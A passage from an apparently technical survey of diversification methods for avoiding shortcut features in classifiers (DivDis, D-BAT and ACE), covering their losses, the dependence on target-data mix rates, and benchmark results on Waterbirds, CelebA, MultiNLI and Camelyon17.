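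MNIST-CIFAR, which pairs zeros with cars and ones with trucks, comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 64 pixels high and 32 wide, with the digit and the vehicle stacked vertically. For target data, Lee and colleagues combined digits and vehicles freely, so the two features were again independent.

### Results with complete correlation

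On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks and 7.0% for a single ordinary network. None of the older methods did better than guessing. Without the class-share term, DivDis reached 77.5% and its results varied more between runs. In a test on the original Waterbirds, setting the expected share to a badly wrong value, 0.1, still left accuracy close to 80%.

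Lee and colleagues also made completely correlated versions of two other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with annotations of their features. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut there is a negation such as "never" or "nobody", which often appears in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

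| Intended feature | Correlated feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

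Guessing would score 50% on the image tasks and 33.3% on the sentences. DivDis beats the other two methods on five of the six tasks and loses to both on wavy hair. Ordinary training already does fairly well on that task, possibly because wavy hair is about as easy to learn as high cheekbones. If so, there was less simplicity bias to correct, and forcing the heads to differ may have lowered the score.

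On MNIST-CIFAR, where the older methods did no better than chance, DivDis classified the vehicle correctly in more than 75% of target images. It had found the harder feature, but its accuracy was below the 95.4% that *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports for a network of a different architecture that was trained on the vehicles alone.

A further test used four predictive features instead of two. Each image was a two-by-two grid with one picture from each of four collections, and all four pictures predicted the label. DivDis with four heads reached 99.4% accuracy on the handwritten digits, 75.1% on photographed house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on the CIFAR photographs. Networks trained to use one feature at a time reached 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. DivDis's accuracy on the CIFAR photographs was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so adding a head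 for each feature does not ensure that the network finds them all. With only two heads, accuracy was lower on every feature.

To test how many labels DivDis needs, Lee and colleagues compared it with two other ways of using extra target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The first added the newly labelled images, all of which broke the correlation, to the ordinary training set. The second, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network as usual and then refitted its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128. Even with randomly chosen labels, DivDis needed substantially fewer than either method.

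This comparison counts labels and ignores other information. DivDis also trained on the unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not use. Those methods needed someone to identify which images broke the correlation, while DivDis did not. The saving in labels is still plausible because choosing from a short list of hypotheses takes few labels. Four are plenty for choosing between two trained classifiers, but very few for learning what a waterbird looks like.

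### Results on other data

Camelyon17 is a medical dataset of small images of lymph-node tissue, to be classified as tumour or normal. Lee and colleagues used 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital that did not contribute to the labelled set. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on test images from outside the training hospitals, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. This is the largest of the experiments, and it tests a real shift between hospitals. But it's weaker evidence that DivDis separates features, because the data had no deliberately added shortcut and accuracy doesn't show which features either head used.

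The chest X-rays contain a real shortcut known to doctors, the drain used to treat a collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease ranks above one without it. For patients without a drain, whom a hospital most needs to find, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. For patients with a drain, it fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902. The selected head therefore seems to have relied a little more on the lung, but a large gap between the two groups remained. The target data for this test contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain, and assembling such data requires knowing about the drain beforehand.

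DivDis did poorly on the standard version of CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the supposed shortcut is gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT when the researchers tuned JTT on images annotated with both hair colour and gender. Tuning for average accuracy instead, which does not require those annotations, lowered JTT to 40.6% and left DivDis at 55.0%. On the original Waterbirds, where a few training images break the correlation, the same change lowered JTT from 86.7% to 62.5% and DivDis from 85.6% to 81.0%. On these ordinary benchmarks, the main advantage of DivDis is therefore that it needs less information for tuning.

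The low score may be due to the sizes of the CelebA groups. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a man's hair is very likely not to be blond. But most women in the training set aren't blond either, with 71,629 images of women with other hair colours and 22,880 of blond women. A rule that labels every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images. Gender therefore doesn't provide a second explanation of the labels, as background does in Waterbirds-CC, and a head that used only gender would have a high cross-entropy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their heads won't differ in a useful way when only one rule fits the training data.

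They also found that, as λ₁ and λ₂ varied, accuracy on held-out labelled images was correlated with worst-group accuracy on the target data. They concluded that labelled images from the training source are enough to tune the method. Daniels and colleagues, whose own method ACE requires disagreement on only some of the inputs, object that DivDis gives no principled rule for choosing λ₁ and λ₂ or deciding when to stop training.

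### What the target data must contain

DivDis can separate two features only if the target data already contains inputs on which they differ. Suppose every cow in the target photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand. An animal head and a background head would agree on every photograph, and their mutual information would be 0.693 if the classes were balanced. Two heads that both used the background would get the same penalty, so the loss would not favor learning the animal.

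A few conflicting images in the target data may not be enough either. If one target image in ten shows an animal on the wrong background, the animal and background heads have a mutual information of 0.368, and the network can lower it by making the heads disagree on images where the features agree. This is why DivDis does best when the features conflict in about half of the target images, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. No one has to label or identify the conflicting images in advance, but the target data must include some, such as photographs of cows on sand.

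## D-BAT: a second classifier trained to contradict the first, and a test of both methods

DivDis rewards two heads for being independent, because heads that disagree as often as possible may still use the same feature. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which rewards disagreement directly. Like DivDis, D-BAT needs a labelled dataset and unlabelled target data, but it trains separate networks one after the other.

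### Training the second classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way. On the cow photographs, it would probably learn the background.
2. Keep the first classifier fixed and start a second network.
3. At each training step, compute the second classifier's cross-entropy on some labelled images and its agreement with the first classifier on some target images.
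4. Adjust the second network to reduce the cross-entropy plus α times the agreement, where α is a weight that the user sets.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "cow" for one target image. The agreement loss for that image is

A = −ln [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers would give different answers if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If the second classifier's probability changes to 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. When the first classifier's probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whatever the second one predicts, so changing the second classifier's prediction on that image cannot reduce the loss.

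With more than two classes, the program keeps the class that one classifier predicts and combines all the others into a second class. For a third or fourth classifier, it averages the agreement loss over all the earlier classifiers.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both classifiers at once, but found this unstable. On a toy problem with points on a plane, it produced two rules, both more complex than the simple rule that ordinary training finds. They preferred to keep the simple rule, since nobody knows in advance whether it is wrong.

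An earlier method by Damien Teney and colleagues makes classifiers differ in their gradients, which describe how each prediction responds to small changes in the input or in an internal representation of it. When Pagliardini and colleagues tried this method with two heads on images that joined two handwritten digits, the method did not learn both digits well. They suggest that two networks can have very different gradients and still use the same information. Teney's group had used up to 96 heads, so the comparison may be unfair to their method.

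Users of D-BAT can choose one of the trained classifiers using some labels, or average their predictions. The average is uncertain where the classifiers conflict, which helps to identify unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images from another dataset. On these images, ordinary groups often assigned their answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT groups' probabilities were below 0.7. On the five training classes, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary groups.

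### The link to discrepancy

Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to use labels from one source to make predictions about another. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a measure of the difference between two sources called discrepancy. For sources P and Q, it is

disc(P, Q) = max | L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′) |

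where L_P(h, h′) is the average loss between the answers of hypotheses h and h′ on inputs from P, and the maximum covers all pairs of hypotheses. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, objected that the pair with the largest difference may include hypotheses that the learning algorithm would never consider, which makes the measure too conservative. Their generalised discrepancy restricts one of the two hypotheses to a smaller set of candidates.

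D-BAT uses a similar restriction. The first classifier's error on the target data is unknown, because the target data has no labels. But suppose that at least one hypothesis fits both the training labels and the true target labels. The first classifier's target error then cannot exceed its largest possible disagreement with a hypothesis that fits the training labels:

L_T(h₁, truth) ≤ max L_T(h₁, h₂), over all h₂ that fit the training labels

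The second classifier is an attempt to find the h₂ that reaches this maximum. Suppose the first classifier uses the background, and 100 of 1,000 target photographs show an animal on the wrong one. If every rule that fits the training labels also labels the other 900 photographs correctly, the largest possible disagreement is 10%. The animal rule reaches this 10%, which is also the first classifier's true error. Without the restriction, the reversed background rule would disagree on all 1,000 photographs, and the bound would be a useless 100%.

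In practice, D-BAT replaces the restriction with a penalty for misclassifying labelled images, so the second classifier can get some of them wrong if that makes it disagree more with the first on the target images. It may also learn to tell the two sets of images apart and answer differently on each.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in an ideal case. Two features, c and s, each take the value 0 or 1 and always equal the label in training. The first classifier predicts c, and the target data contains only the two conflicting combinations, in equal numbers. When c = 1 and s = 0, the first classifier predicts 1, so the second does best to predict 0. When c = 0 and s = 1, the second does best to predict 1. Both predictions equal s, which also fits every training label, so the second classifier learns s. The proof depends on the features always conflicting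 in the target data.

### Whether the loss measures disagreement correctly

A network cannot learn directly from a count of disagreements, because the count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. D-BAT and related methods therefore use a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, asked whether a classifier that minimises such a substitute also strikes the best balance between disagreeing on target data and agreeing on training data. They prove that two substitutes from other work can fail this test when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. They propose replacing them with

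−ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the second classifier gives to the first one's answer. They prove that this loss passes the test for two classes and claim the same for any larger number.

The result supports D-BAT's loss more than it corrects it. If the first classifier is certain, so that p₁ is 1, the agreement loss above reduces to −ln(1 − p₂), which is the same formula. Marchant and colleagues' only comment on D-BAT is that it has no formal guarantee. In their tests, their loss did better than the two older substitutes at estimating a model's error on new data and at detecting harmful changes in the data. These tests don't show whether it would help a second classifier find a different feature, and more disagreement doesn't always help with that.

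### Accuracy on six datasets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets with a complete correlation and three more natural ones. In the first three, the intended feature was the shape of a coloured digit, a piece of clothing joined to a digit, or a vehicle joined to a digit (the MNIST-CIFAR images). One of the more natural datasets, Office-Home, contains 65 kinds of everyday object. The networks trained on its product pictures and clip art, then classified real photographs.

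The table gives the test accuracy of a single network. The target data came from the same distribution as the test data in the first pair of columns, and from a different distribution in the second pair.

| | Ordinary training, same distribution | D-BAT, same distribution | Ordinary training, different distribution | D-BAT, different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
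| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Guessing would score 10% on the coloured digits in the first test, 20% in the second (which used only five digits), and 50% on the joined images. On all three artificial datasets, D-BAT therefore recovered a feature that ordinary training missed, although its 58.0% on vehicles is only a little better than guessing. The target images in that test paired the digits with frogs, cats and other things that were not cars or trucks.

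These scores are for the better of the two classifiers, which the researchers chose using labelled validation images. The shortcut was random in the validation images of the three artificial datasets, so those images supplied the same kind of information that a person labelling ambiguous inputs would.

The gain on Camelyon17 is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the disagreement, because the weight on disagreement, α, was so small. The best value there was 0.000001, the lowest that Pagliardini and colleagues tried. Across all their experiments, α ranged from 1 down to that value. They explain that large networks can more easily disagree without learning a new feature, and that when the target data resembles the training data, too high an α can force the second classifier to make errors.

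### The controlled study

Benoit and colleagues compared the D-BAT and DivDis losses while varying how often the features conflicted in the target data. They report this as the spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule agree, so a ratio of 0.25 is a mix rate of 75%. To compare the losses alone, they built DivDis-Seq, which uses the DivDis loss but trains its classifiers one after the other, as D-BAT does.

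The first example uses points in a square. The intended rule separates left from right, and the shortcut separates top from bottom. The training points lie only in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules give the same labels. Each classifier is a straight line through the centre, and the first one has learned the shortcut. The percentages below are the accuracy each possible second classifier would have on points spread evenly over the whole square.

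| Mix rate | Spurious ratio | D-BAT's second classifier | DivDis-Seq's second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | The intended rule (100%) | A diagonal line (75%) |
| 75% | 0.25 | A tilted line that misclassifies some training points | A line 34° from the intended one (83%) |
| 50% | 0.5 | The shortcut with its answers reversed (50%) | The intended rule (100%) |

At a mix rate of 100%, the intended rule contradicts the shortcut on every target point. This is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis-Seq penalises it because each rule's answer can be predicted from the other's. The diagonal line avoids the penalty by disagreeing with the shortcut on exactly half the points. At a mix rate of 50%, the intended rule is independent of the shortcut, so DivDis-Seq finds it. D-BAT can increase the disagreement by reversing the shortcut everywhere, even though this gets every training label wrong.

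Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on the joined images, using a small network. On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 100%, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at 50%. A method's accuracy could drop by as much as 30 percentage points away from its best setting. Every method's accuracy fell towards chance as the mix rate approached zero.

The effect was much weaker on CelebA-CC, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender. The table gives average test accuracy:

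| Mix rate | Spurious ratio | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method still did best at its predicted setting, but scored less than two points higher there than at the other setting with conflicting images. At a mix rate of 100%, which should favour D-BAT, the two methods scored almost the same. The exact mix rate may therefore matter less on natural photographs than on joined images, although both methods scored at least eight points lower with no conflicting images.

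### Why both losses depend on the mix rate

Suppose one classifier uses the animal and the other uses the background. A user wants this pair, so both losses should be low for it. But the losses depend on how often the two features conflict in the target data, and training the classifiers does not change this frequency. The table assumes that the classes are balanced and, for the D-BAT loss, that each classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to the class it predicts.

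| Mix rate | Mutual information of the correct pair | D-BAT loss of the correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 3.53 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

At a mix rate of 10%, the animal and background rules disagree on 100 of 1,000 target photographs, and DivDis penalises the correct pair. The second classifier would have to disagree with the background rule on 500 photographs to become independent of it while keeping its classes balanced. It could keep using the animal on the 100 conflicting photographs and give wrong answers on 400 of the other 900, which would reduce the mutual information to zero. To minimise the D-BAT loss, it would have to give wrong answers on all 900.

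The labelled images work against this, and the analysis by Marchant and colleagues lets us calculate when they fail to prevent it in D-BAT. Cows on grass make up half of the training photographs and, at a mix rate of 50%, a quarter of the target photographs. If a classifier cannot tell which set a photograph came from, calling these cows "camel" adds 0.5 to its training error and 0.25 to its disagreement. With a weight of α on disagreement, this is worthwhile only if 0.25α is greater than 0.5, so α must exceed 2. For a mix rate of m, the threshold is 1/(1 − m), or about 1.1 when m is 10%.

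This may explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. Pagliardini and colleagues used balanced target data when D-BAT reached 73.3% on the vehicles, although the square example suggests that balanced data should make it fail. Their weights were never above 1, while Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5 in their main comparison. But the weight can't be the whole explanation. Benoit and colleagues also chose the best weight separately for each mix rate, and D-BAT still did best at 100% and DivDis at 50%. A low weight protects the correct answers on ordinary images, but it also pushes the network less strongly to learn a harder feature.

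### Architecture and pretraining

Even with suitable target data, the second classifier may learn an unintended feature. Many rules fit the training labels and disagree with the first classifier. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture and its pretraining, the earlier training on other images that sets its starting weights.

Benoit and colleagues tested ten combinations of architecture and pretraining method, two trained from scratch and eight pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows some of them, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. ViT-B/16, like ResNet-50, is a common image architecture. Supervised pretraining uses ImageNet's labels, while MoCo-v2 and MAE use only the images.

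| Network | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |

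The second-best network scored between 10 and 21 percentage points lower than the best, depending on the method and dataset. No network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance, since the MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was well behind the best network on both tasks.

DivDis's 70.5% on Waterbirds-CC is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The two figures are not directly comparable because Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training. On Office-Home, D-BAT's 79.2% was 3.3 points higher than the 75.9% scored by the first, ordinary classifier, so most of the accuracy came from the network itself.

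Benoit and colleagues also checked whether the second classifiers had learned arbitrary rules. To score a rule, they labelled data with it, trained two networks on those labels from different random starts, and measured how often the networks agreed on new images. A high score means that the rule suits that kind of network. On a set of CIFAR-10 images with a planted shortcut, the intended rule scored 0.83 and random labels on the unfamiliar images scored 0.63. The rules found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, but their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%. The second classifiers had therefore learned rules that suited the network, but not the intended rule.

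### Whether more hypotheses help

Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more classifiers helps when two miss the intended feature. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset and increased the number of classifiers from two to five, but this never closed the gap to the best network. On Waterbirds-CC, the best D-BAT classifier stayed at 57.1% accuracy, while DivDis rose from 49.4% with two heads to 51.7% with three, then fell to 48.4% with five. Accuracy also fell when they increased the number of DivDis heads to as many as 64. They suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to minimise.

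They also prove that making hypotheses differ does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. For n target images with two classes, they construct 2n − 1 hypotheses. Any two agree on at most half of the images, and none is right on more than half. With four images whose correct labels are all 0, the seven hypotheses are 0101, 0011, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1001 and 1111. The first six get two images right and the last gets none. With 1,024 images, there are 2,047 such hypotheses. A method that uses two or three hypotheses therefore succeeds only if the network already tends towards useful rules.

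This is consistent with the four-picture test by Lee and colleagues, in which four heads did better than two. Each image contained four planted features, so two heads could not represent them all separately. Extra heads can help when there are more features to find, but do little when the network has trouble learning the intended feature at all.

### How target data influences which features are found

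Benoit and colleagues showed in a further experiment that the best network can change when only the target data changes. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the group as the intended label. They then chose about 12,000 training images on which two other rules gave the same labels. One of these shortcuts suited a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of network, and the other suited ResNet-18. Both networks trained on the same images with D-BAT, using one of two target sets:

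| Target data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut always conflicts with the intended rule, and ResNet-18's does so half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's shortcut always conflicts with the intended rule, and the MLP's does so half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when the target data always contradicted the shortcut it tended to learn, and performed close to chance otherwise. The researchers designed the data to produce this reversal, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often. It also shows that the same images can have different mix rates for different shortcuts, such as 100% for one and 50% for another. The relevant rate is the one for the shortcut the first classifier learned.

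The features these methods discover therefore depend partly on the choice of target data. If the background varies in the target photographs but cows always appear under cloud and camels in sunshine, a second classifier trained to contradict a background classifier could learn either the animal or the weather. Nothing in the data favours the animal, so the network will probably learn whichever is easier.

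Making target data artificially does not remove this problem. Pagliardini and colleagues tried searching near a training input for a small change that would make the two classifiers disagree. This worked for points on a plane but not for images and deep networks, because tiny changes to an image can alter a network's answer without changing any recognisable feature. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) instead blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3 and trains several heads to disagree on the blurred images. This may help a system recognise unfamiliar images, but it would not separate a cow from a grass background, because the blurred image still contains both.

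Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting target data with a suitable spurious ratio, or estimating the ratio and combining the two losses accordingly. Both are difficult when the shortcut is unknown. For example, D-BAT's ideal target data contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, and a user would already have to know the shortcut to collect it.

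## ACE: disagreement on only some of the inputs

DivDis and D-BAT work best at different mix rates, so a user who doesn't know the rate has little basis for choosing between them. In September 2025, Daniels and colleagues published a third method, ACE, which pushes the heads to disagree on a minimum number of target inputs and leaves the others alone. The user only has to supply a lower limit on the mix rate.

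Aligned AI, the company behind the tank detector of Leask and colleagues, paid for part of the research, and its founders, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, are among the six authors. The company also has a patent pending. According to Prosecution Insights' page *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*, the claims in one of its US applications cover a loss that rewards parts of a model for disagreeing on a subset of unlabelled data. An examiner rejected the claims in January 2026 as obvious in light of earlier applications, but the rejection was not final, and the application was still pending in late May.

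The company had announced an algorithm called ACE two years before the paper. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) reported that an agent trained with ACE got the coin 72% of the time in CoinRun, a video game in which agents tend to learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The best earlier software got it 59% of the time, and random play about 55%. The 2025 paper tests classifiers, so its results are not evidence for or against the CoinRun result.

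### One training step

ACE trains two heads on a shared network, as DivDis does. Each step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of labelled images and a batch of target images through the network, and compute each head's cross-entropy on the labelled ones.
2. Give every target image two scores. One is the probability that the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel", and the other is the probability of the reverse.
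3. For each of these two directions, select the images with the highest scores. The assumed minimum mix rate determines how many.
4. Give each selected image a pair of opposite pseudo-labels, which are answers that the program treats as labels although no person supplied them. Compute each head's cross-entropy on its own pseudo-labels.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the labelled images plus a weighted loss on the pseudo-labels.

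Suppose the target batch contains 100 photographs and the user assumes a minimum mix rate of 0.1. The program then needs ten disagreements. It selects the five photographs most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second, and the five most likely to get the reverse. The other 90 add nothing to the loss, so the heads may agree or disagree on them.

The next table shows the scores for three of the photographs, if the first head has begun to use the animal and the second uses the background:

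| Photograph | First head's probability of "cow" | Second head's probability of "cow" | Score for "cow, camel" | Score for "camel, cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Camel on grass | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The cow on sand has a high score in the first direction. If the program selects it, the first head gets the pseudo-label "cow" and the second gets "camel". With p₁ and p₂ as the two heads' probabilities of "cow", the photograph's loss is

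−ln p₁ − ln(1 − p₂)

which is 0.73 here and falls to 0.10 if both heads become 95% confident in their pseudo-labels. The cow on grass scores poorly in both directions, so the program will probably ignore it.

The program selects inputs by rank, whether or not the heads already give different answers. Early in training, both heads may use the background and agree on all 100 photographs, but the program still selects ten and trains the heads to disagree on them. Some of these early choices will be poor, so Daniels and colleagues start the minimum at zero and raise it by the same amount after each pass through the data.

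### Three arguments for the loss

Daniels and colleagues argue first that ACE places the boundary between classes where there are few inputs. This is a standard argument for self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Pseudo-labels push each head towards confident answers, so a boundary through a dense group of similar photographs produces a higher loss than one through the gap between two groups.

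The argument assumes that the inputs form separate groups, each with one combination of features. One of the test datasets satisfies this by design. Lee and colleagues had spread the points of their toy problem evenly over a square, and Daniels and colleagues replaced them with a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter. Photographs may not have gaps between groups. For example, a photograph of a cow standing where a meadow meets a beach falls between the meadow group and the beach group.

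Another argument for ACE is that both heads can train together without becoming unstable. Pagliardini and colleagues had to train the D-BAT classifiers in sequence, so if the first learns a blend of animal and background, the second learns to contradict that blend. Unlike the D-BAT loss, an ACE pseudo-label also changes a head's prediction on photographs where the other head is undecided, so two undecided heads can come to disagree.

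This helps only if the early pseudo-labels are mostly right. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that self-training can be unstable and reinforce a model's mistakes. If the program gives "cow, camel" to a poorly lit cow on grass, both heads will be more confident in that error at the next step, and the photograph will more likely be among the five again. Raising the minimum gradually reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

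Their third argument is mathematical and concerns proper scoring rules, which here means losses that are lowest for the correct pair of hypotheses. They prove that the DivDis loss is a proper scoring rule at only one mix rate, and that the D-BAT loss is one only when the features conflict on every target input. The ACE loss is one whenever the minimum rate for each direction is no higher than the true rate.

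For example, suppose that one head classifies the cow photographs by the animal, the other by the background, and each gives a probability of 0.99 to its answer. If at least five photographs in the batch conflict in each direction, the program can fill all ten places with conflicts, and the average loss is 0.02. This holds at a mix rate of 10%, 50% or 100%. If only two conflict in each direction, the program must fill the other six places with photographs on which the heads rightly agree. Each of those has a loss of 4.6, which raises the average to 2.8. The heads can then reduce their loss by giving wrong answers.

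For simplicity, the proof selects from the whole target set at once, but training selects from one small batch at a time. If exactly 5% of the target photographs conflict in a given direction, about 44% of random batches of 100 will contain fewer than five of them. Even an accurate minimum therefore produces some wrong pseudo-labels, so a cautious user would set it slightly below the expected rate.

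Setting the minimum very low is also a problem, because ACE is then not much stricter than ordinary training. If 50 of the 100 photographs conflict and the minimum is 0.1, the heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing on only ten of the 50. Daniels and colleagues point out that being a proper scoring rule is necessary but not sufficient, since ordinary training passes that test too. It gives a perfect score to the correct pair, but also to two copies of the background rule. The minimum therefore has to be no higher than the real rate, but fairly close to it.

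### Six datasets and five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested these predictions on six datasets with complete correlations. Three are artificial: the clustered points, clothing joined to digits, and the MNIST-CIFAR images. The others are Waterbirds-CC, a version of CelebA-CC where the features are hair colour and gender, and a version of MultiNLI where every contradiction in the training data contains a negation and no other pair of sentences does. For each dataset, they set the mix rate of the target data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran every method with three random seeds.

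They ran ACE with an assumed minimum of 0.1 and again with 0.5, and compared it with D-BAT, DivDis and ordinary training. The main score covered both features, so a method scored well only if one head learned the intended feature and the other learned the shortcut.

ACE did better than the earlier methods when its minimum was no higher than the actual mix rate and fairly close to it, as the theory predicts. It lost this advantage in other cases. A minimum of 0.5 is too high for target data with a mix rate of 10% or 25%, and a minimum of 0.1 requires very little disagreement when the features always conflict, the one case in which D-BAT has the right loss. Gradually raising the minimum made a large difference to the 0.5 setting at low mix rates and a small difference to the 0.1 setting.

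The 0.5 setting was more robust for worst-group accuracy on the intended feature. On the three natural datasets, it roughly matched or beat every other method at nearly all mix rates.

Two details of the comparison may have lowered D-BAT's performance. Because D-BAT needs a separate network for each classifier, the researchers trained each network for half as many passes through the data as the other methods, with batches half the size. They also tuned the weight on disagreement only at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 50%, and used the same weight at the other rates. They reported that the best settings varied little between mix rates, but Benoit and colleagues chose a weight for each rate separately.

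ACE also needs to know something about the balance between the two directions. At a mix rate of 50%, the natural datasets split as follows:

| | Share of target data in the larger direction | Share in the smaller direction |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 40% | 10% |
| CelebA-CC | 49% | 1% |
| MultiNLI | 47% | 3% |

In CelebA-CC, the larger group is dark-haired women and the smaller is blond men. A minimum of 0.5 divided evenly would require 25% in each direction, more than the smaller group contains in any of the three datasets. Even a minimum of 0.1, or 5% in each direction, would be too high for CelebA-CC and MultiNLI. The researchers therefore used a separate minimum for each direction only on the three balanced datasets and a combined minimum on the natural ones. This choice significantly affected accuracy, and a user with unfamiliar data might not know which version to use.

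The imbalance also affects DivDis, whose ideal mix rate is 50% only if at least one of the two features is evenly split. In CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 75%, 92% of people have dark hair and 20% are men. Two independent features with those shares would conflict on 0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.20, or about 75%, of the photographs. So 75% is the mix rate at which hair colour and gender are independent in this dataset and the DivDis loss does not penalise the correct pair.

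### Choosing the minimum without labels

A user may know enough about the target data to set a minimum directly. For example, the people running a wildlife survey might know roughly how many of their camera traps stand in unusual terrain. Otherwise, Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the minimum from the validation loss, which they compute on held-out labelled images and held-out unlabelled target images.

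The user trains ACE many times with different minimums. While the minimum is below the true mix rate, the program can find enough photographs on which the features conflict, and the loss should stay roughly level. Once the minimum exceeds the true rate, the program has to select photographs on which the features agree, and the loss should rise. The user picks the highest minimum before the rise.

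This signal was very strong on the two artificial image datasets and moderately strong on the other two, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The weak point is deciding how large a rise must be to count. The researchers set the cutoff at the 20th percentile of the estimated distribution of validation losses. They knew the true mix rates and test scores when they chose it, and they describe it as ad hoc. Nobody has shown that the same cutoff works on other datasets or networks. The search also takes many training runs.

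The same validation loss is useful for choosing learning rates and deciding when to stop training. Across the datasets, it was almost perfectly correlated with ACE's test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. Lee and colleagues had concluded that labelled images from the training source are enough to tune DivDis, but Daniels and colleagues found no correlation between DivDis's loss on such images and its test accuracy. ACE models with a lower loss on these images tended to do worse on the test, plausibly because the shortcut alone fits the images perfectly.

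### Ordinary Waterbirds

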